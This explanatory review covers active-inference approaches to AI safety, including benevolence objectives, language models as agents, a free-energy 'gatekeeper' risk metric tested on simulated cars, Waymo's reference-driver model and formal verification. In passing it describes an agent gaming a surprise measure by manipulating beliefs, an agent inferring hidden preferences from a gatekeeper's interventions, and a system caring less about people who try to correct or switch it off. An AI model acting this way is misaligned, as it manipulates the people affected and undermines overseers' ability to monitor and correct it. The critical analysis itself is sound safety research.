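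Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent should have benevolence as its objective. Whether this works depends on how one measures benevolence, and an agent can game a measure based on surprise. An event to which a person gives a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. If a robot first persuades the person to expect the event with probability 0.5, the surprise falls to 0.69 nats, so the measured harm drops although the event is the same. To rule this out, a designer would have to specify which changes to a person's beliefs are legitimate, which the formula does not do.

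All of this is still a sketch, and Da Costa and colleagues say that the agents it requires do not exist yet. They also consider a route that needs no theory of mind, as with gut bacteria, which are broadly aligned with their host without any idea of what it wants. They want to know which kinds of interaction leave every member of a group well off according to its own model, a state they call a free-energy equilibrium. Some simulations suggest that populations drift towards an equilibrium in which every member shares the same model, though possibly only on an evolutionary timescale.

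### Where language models fit

Most AI systems people use today are built on language models, which nobody designed as active inference agents. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that they are close to being such agents anyway. Training a model to predict text resembles perception, and its answers are actions, since people publish them, follow them or pass them to other software. The models lacked a fast loop from those actions back into their learning. Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to close this loop, and predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves and begin to change the world to fit their predictions. The paper predates the common use of language models as agents that see the results of their own actions during a task.

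Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, discussed the comparison in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Filan objected that the loop is already closed, because a model reads each word it has just produced. Kulveit agreed that this happens while the model is running, but pointed out that it does not feed into the training that gives the model most of its understanding.

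They also discussed what could serve as preferences. Kulveit explained that in living things, the theory relies on "fixed priors". A brain cannot get used to a falling body temperature by changing its expectations, so it has to act. A language model that has only learned to predict text has nothing equivalent. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant, may partly serve this purpose by fixing its beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan replied that people can strip the safety fine-tuning from a very large model for less than a hundred dollars, which would be strange if those beliefs were deeply embedded. Kulveit accepted that the mechanism is quite different in humans, who build their whole picture of the world with the fixed priors already in place.

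Kulveit likes the idea of a "physics of agency" and thinks it would improve the chances of solving alignment, but is unsure whether the free energy principle can explain as much as its supporters hope. The theory reminds Kulveit of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists could not yet tell which formulations were equivalent. Kulveit thinks the equations are compatible with reinforcement learning and describes the preference for active inference as partly a matter of taste.

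### Alignment from the inside

If safety training can be removed that easily, that is an argument for making alignment part of how a system works. The cognitive scientist Adam Safron and the podcaster Michael Garfield, who both presented at the 2025 symposium, discuss that idea in a series on world models. The first episode, which Garfield describes in *Continual Learning*, covers how to get from "brittle, post-hoc safety patches" to "intrinsic, system-level alignment", and whether a machine needs its own goals and motivation in order to think. Safron and Garfield joined Friston, Alexander Ororbia and Hongju Pae for a roundtable at the symposium.

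So far this is a research direction, and Safron and Garfield have not proposed a design that others could test. Values spread throughout a system would be harder for an attacker to remove, but equally hard for its developers to correct if the values turned out to be wrong.

In November 2025, the Active Inference Institute announced that Pae had become a research fellow, to study how artificial agents form a perspective, keep their emotional states coherent and reach "developmental alignment". The announcement does not define the phrase, which seems to refer to values that form as an agent develops. Pae is also the second author of the prisoner's dilemma paper, which ends with a similar idea. Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand in the experiments, but they suggest that an agent could instead adjust it through experience, caring more about partners who reciprocate and less about those who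 exploit the agent.

They have not built this yet. It would address the exploitation they found, and it seems reasonable between two machines. It would be riskier in an AI system that serves people, because the system would come to care less about anyone it judged uncooperative, and it could easily judge a person that way for trying to correct it or switch it off.

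## Measuring the risk of AI systems with free energy

An agent that learns its values can learn the wrong ones, which is a reason to have a second system check it. Michael Walters and Rafael Kaufmann contributed to the 2024 symposium's abstract book. About three months later, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) proposed such a check in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* and tested it on simulated cars.

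The gatekeeper has access to the agent's plans, predicts where they lead, and gives the predictions a risk score based on the preferences of the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the outcome. If the score is too high, the gatekeeper intervenes. The agent has no access to the stakeholders' preferences, which should make reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers didn't want) harder. However, a capable agent could infer the preferences from when the gatekeeper intervenes.

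### From free energy to a risk score

Walters and colleagues call the score Cumulative Risk Exposure. They start from variational free energy, which they write as an energy minus the entropy of the belief q, which measures how widely q spreads over the hidden states. To score a plan, they average over the observations the model predicts under that plan and replace the generative model with one biased towards the stakeholders' preferences. The result is the expected free energy, which is a preference term minus the expected information gain.

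Subtracting the information gain makes sense for an explorer, but a gatekeeper that did so would rate a plan as safer because there was more to find out along the way. Walters and colleagues therefore also consider a variant from earlier work by Beren Millidge and others, the "free energy of the future", which adds the information gain. (Its preference term also differs slightly, since it uses preferences over outcomes given the hidden state.) They suggest adding where unexpected behaviour is dangerous, and subtracting in fields such as research, corporate strategy or entertainment. Their general formula allows both:

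G_t = energy ± H/β

CRE = Σ γᵏ G_{t+k}, summed over k up to τ

The energy is the preference term, −E[ln p̃(o)], where E is the average over predicted outcomes and p̃(o) is the stakeholders' preference distribution. H is the expected information gain. The variable t is the present step, k counts the steps ahead, and τ is the last step the gatekeeper evaluates. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and β sets the weight of the preferences relative to the uncertainty. Each G_t depends on the plan, the gatekeeper's beliefs and the preferences.

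Stakeholders express their preferences through a loss L, which is higher for worse outcomes. The formula p̃(L) = e^(−βL)/Z converts this loss into a probability distribution, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The negative logarithm of p̃ is βL plus a constant, so the risk at each step becomes β times the expected loss, plus or minus H. Stakeholders can set β by saying how many times more desirable the best outcome is than the worst. β is the logarithm of that ratio, divided by the difference between the two losses.

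In an example with invented numbers, a gatekeeper supervises a delivery van, looks three steps ahead with γ at 0.9, and intervenes when the score is above 3. A crash has a loss of 100. The van's fast plan has a crash probability of 1, 2 and 4 percent in the three steps, so the expected losses are 1, 2 and 4, and the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 4 = 5.44. A careful plan has a crash probability of 0.1 percent per step, plus a loss of 0.5 per step for the delay, so its expected loss is 0.6 per step and its score is 1.46. The gatekeeper stops the fast plan and allows the careful one.

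These scores are in units of loss (the risk divided by β, without the constant) and are calculated as if there were nothing to learn on the way. Suppose the van could also take an unfamiliar shortcut, with the same expected losses as the careful plan but 0.1 nats of information to gain at each step. If the stakeholders find a trouble-free step a thousand times as desirable as a crash, β is ln 1,000 ÷ 100 = 0.069, and the 0.1 nats convert to 0.1 ÷ 0.069 = 1.45 units of loss per step. If the designer chooses to add this term, the shortcut scores 4.99 and the gatekeeper stops it. Subtracting it instead gives −2.07, the best score of the three plans.

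If the stakeholders feared crashes more and made the ratio a million to one, β would double and, oddly, the uncertainty would count half as much against the shortcut.

Walters and colleagues say that their framework accounts for uncertainty about both the preferences and the world. Uncertainty about the world enters through the averages over q and through H. They note that 1/β can incorporate confidence in the preferences, since a lower β flattens the distribution and gives H more weight. But β would then reflect both the strength of the preferences and confidence in them, so someone who only mildly dislikes crashes and someone who isn't sure how bad they are would end up with the same flat distribution. β also can't represent doubt about which of two outcomes is worse, because e^(−βL) always keeps the loss function's order.

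### Gatekeepers on a simulated highway

Walters and colleagues put 24 cars on a track in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. Twelve were background traffic, set to change lanes readily to make the road difficult. The other twelve, the cars under study, could drive in either of two styles. "Hotshot" cars tailgate and push into gaps, while "Defensive" cars keep their distance. Walters and colleagues remark that Hotshot is a fair model of ordinary drivers in many parts of the world. Fixed rules control speed and lane changes in both styles. The cars don't learn, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the preferences prevents reward hacking.

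All twelve studied cars started as Hotshots, and either four or all twelve had a gatekeeper, making up a sixth or half of all traffic. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps long, and computed its car's expected loss. The loss combined the car's deviation from a target speed, a penalty for collisions, and a measure of how near its neighbours were and how fast the gap was closing. The gatekeeper then replaced its car's expected loss with the neighbourhood average, so high expected losses among its neighbours could make a car drive defensively. It switched the car to Defensive when the average rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the two thresholds kept cars from rapidly switching back and forth.

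Walters and colleagues ran each set-up 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps per run. For comparison, they also ran the simulation with all twelve cars permanently Hotshot and with all twelve permanently Defensive. They measured the loss and its components, and the share of runs in which a studied car had crashed.

When all twelve cars had gatekeepers, they matched the Hotshots' speed score in the first half of the run while driving almost as defensively as the Defensive cars. Around step 25, their loss was well below that of either comparison group. They crashed about as rarely as the Defensive cars in the first half but did worse later. When only four cars had gatekeepers, crashes were slightly but measurably below the Hotshot level. For most of the run, typically 10 to 40 percent of the studied cars were in Defensive mode. Walters and colleagues plot the crash results with 90 percent confidence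 intervals but don't state the size of the reduction.

In their abstract, they go further and claim that even a few gatekeepers can bring "significant positive externalities", which suggests benefits for cars that don't have one. A careful driver plausibly makes the road safer for everyone nearby, but the crash measure combines studied cars with and without gatekeepers. With four gatekeepers, the small improvement could therefore come entirely from those four cars. The paper doesn't compare the eight cars without gatekeepers to the same cars in the all-Hotshot runs, which would be needed to support the claim.

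Free energy plays almost no part in the experiment. The gatekeepers could observe everything, and Walters and colleagues assumed that the loss captured the preferences exactly, so they dropped the uncertainty term (± H). Cumulative Risk Exposure then reduces to the expected loss, discounted and summed over time, a standard quantity in decision theory. They acknowledge this and expect the full formula to be useful when some information is hidden. The experiment is decent evidence that it helps to look ahead and slow down when trouble is likely, but it provides no evidence that the ± H term improves safety.

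### What the gatekeeper has to know

Walters and colleagues contrast their proposal with approaches that need massive amounts of data or very complex models of the world. Their comparisons include Guaranteed Safe AI, which seeks to derive formal guarantees about a system's behaviour from a rigorous world model, and Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would act cautiously within the limits of its world model and might need enormous computing power. With Cumulative Risk Exposure, they write, stakeholders "need only specify their preferences".

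That may be true of the stakeholders, but the gatekeeper needs much more. It has to predict what will happen to compute an expected loss, and in the experiment it could use the simulator's own probabilities, a better world model than anyone has for a real road. Simulating 128 futures also requires the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, which sensors would have to supply on a real road, although Walters and colleagues point out that the gatekeeper judged risk from a single number, the loss, without a real car's suite of sensors. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge a "strong overlap" with the other approaches, since all of them build probabilistic world models. They make a more modest and more convincing claim there, that free energy is a natural way to express safety specifications in such models.

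Detailed modelling may also become easier. In the programme thesis for Safeguarded AI at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) proposes using AI to expand mathematical modelling and formal verification far beyond their present speed, scale and scope.

Rare disasters are harder for a gatekeeper to handle. If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening within the horizon, a set of 128 simulated futures will miss it 88 percent of the time. Walters and colleagues made collisions fairly common so they could measure them, and the closeness term in the loss gives some warning before a crash. But somebody had to know that tailgating leads to crashes to write that term, and the worst failures of an AI system may not have such familiar warning signs.

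Specifying the preferences also took some work. The loss function has seven constants, and Walters and colleagues set several of them by rule of thumb, along with the central threshold of 2. They expect thresholds to be easier to choose where the loss has a real unit such as dollars. They also say that anyone who wants fewer collisions need only change the preferences or raise the collision penalty. In their experiment, this could reduce collisions only so far, because a gatekeeper's strictest option was to switch the car to Defensive, and Defensive cars crashed as well.

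Stakeholders may also disagree. In the delivery example, a customer in a hurry might put the loss from delay at 3 per step instead of 0.5. The careful plan would then score 7.56 and the fast plan still 5.44, so the fast plan would count as less risky, although it is far more likely to end in a crash. "Risk" here means distance from what someone wants, so the score depends on whose preferences it uses. Walters and colleagues suggest minimising the sum of the agents' free energies, which can lead to solutions that selfish agents would not reach. But their simulation involved no conflict of values, because every studied car had the same loss function.

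### A model of how people avoid crashes

Waymo uses active inference to estimate what a competent human driver would do in an emergency. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, and avoid harsh braking and collisions. Surprise builds up as events depart from these preferences, and when it reaches a threshold, the model makes a new plan. The researchers, from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, tuned the model by hand on two types of emergency, then tested it on a third, in which another car turns into the driver's path at an intersection. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of human reaction times in a driving simulator.

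The model also crashes in situations where people do. In one scenario, an oncoming car veered directly towards the driver. Most of the human participants collided with it, and the model did in 82 percent of its runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced this to 52 percent, but made it a less accurate model of human drivers.

Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for "Reference Driver", and uses it as a benchmark for assessing how well its cars avoid crashes. In the company's announcement, Friston says that the work is "exactly what active inference was built for", which is to give autonomous machines situational awareness. This is a little misleading, since the model is meant to represent people, and the study does not test it as a controller for Waymo's cars.

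Schumann and colleagues also removed the information-seeking part of expected free energy, and the model's behaviour hardly changed, except for reaction times behind a braking car. They keep this part because it matters when something blocks the driver's view. Still, neither driving study gives much support to information seeking, the feature that most clearly distinguishes active inference from ordinary planning.

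Crash records are better evidence of the safety of Waymo's cars than the model's match with human reactions, which doesn't show that the cars are safe. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. These figures don't test active inference.

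### Checking a model instead of sampling it

In its June 2026 newsletter, the Active Inference Institute highlighted a livestream by James McClure and Gethin Norman called "Formal Verification of Discrete Active Inference Systems in PRISM". PRISM is a probabilistic model checker. The user writes a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random and states a property in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. PRISM checks whether the model has that property. For an agent crossing a frozen lake, the property might be that its probability of falling into a hole within 20 moves is below 1 percent.

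An exhaustive check covers every path through the model, including rare accidents that a gatekeeper with 128 sampled futures can easily miss. That would be much stronger evidence than a set of simulated runs, but only about the model. If the modeller leaves out a patch of thin ice, the proof won't cover it, and someone still has to decide which properties define safety. The number of states also multiplies with every moving part, so a highway with 24 cars would be far harder to check than one agent on a small grid.
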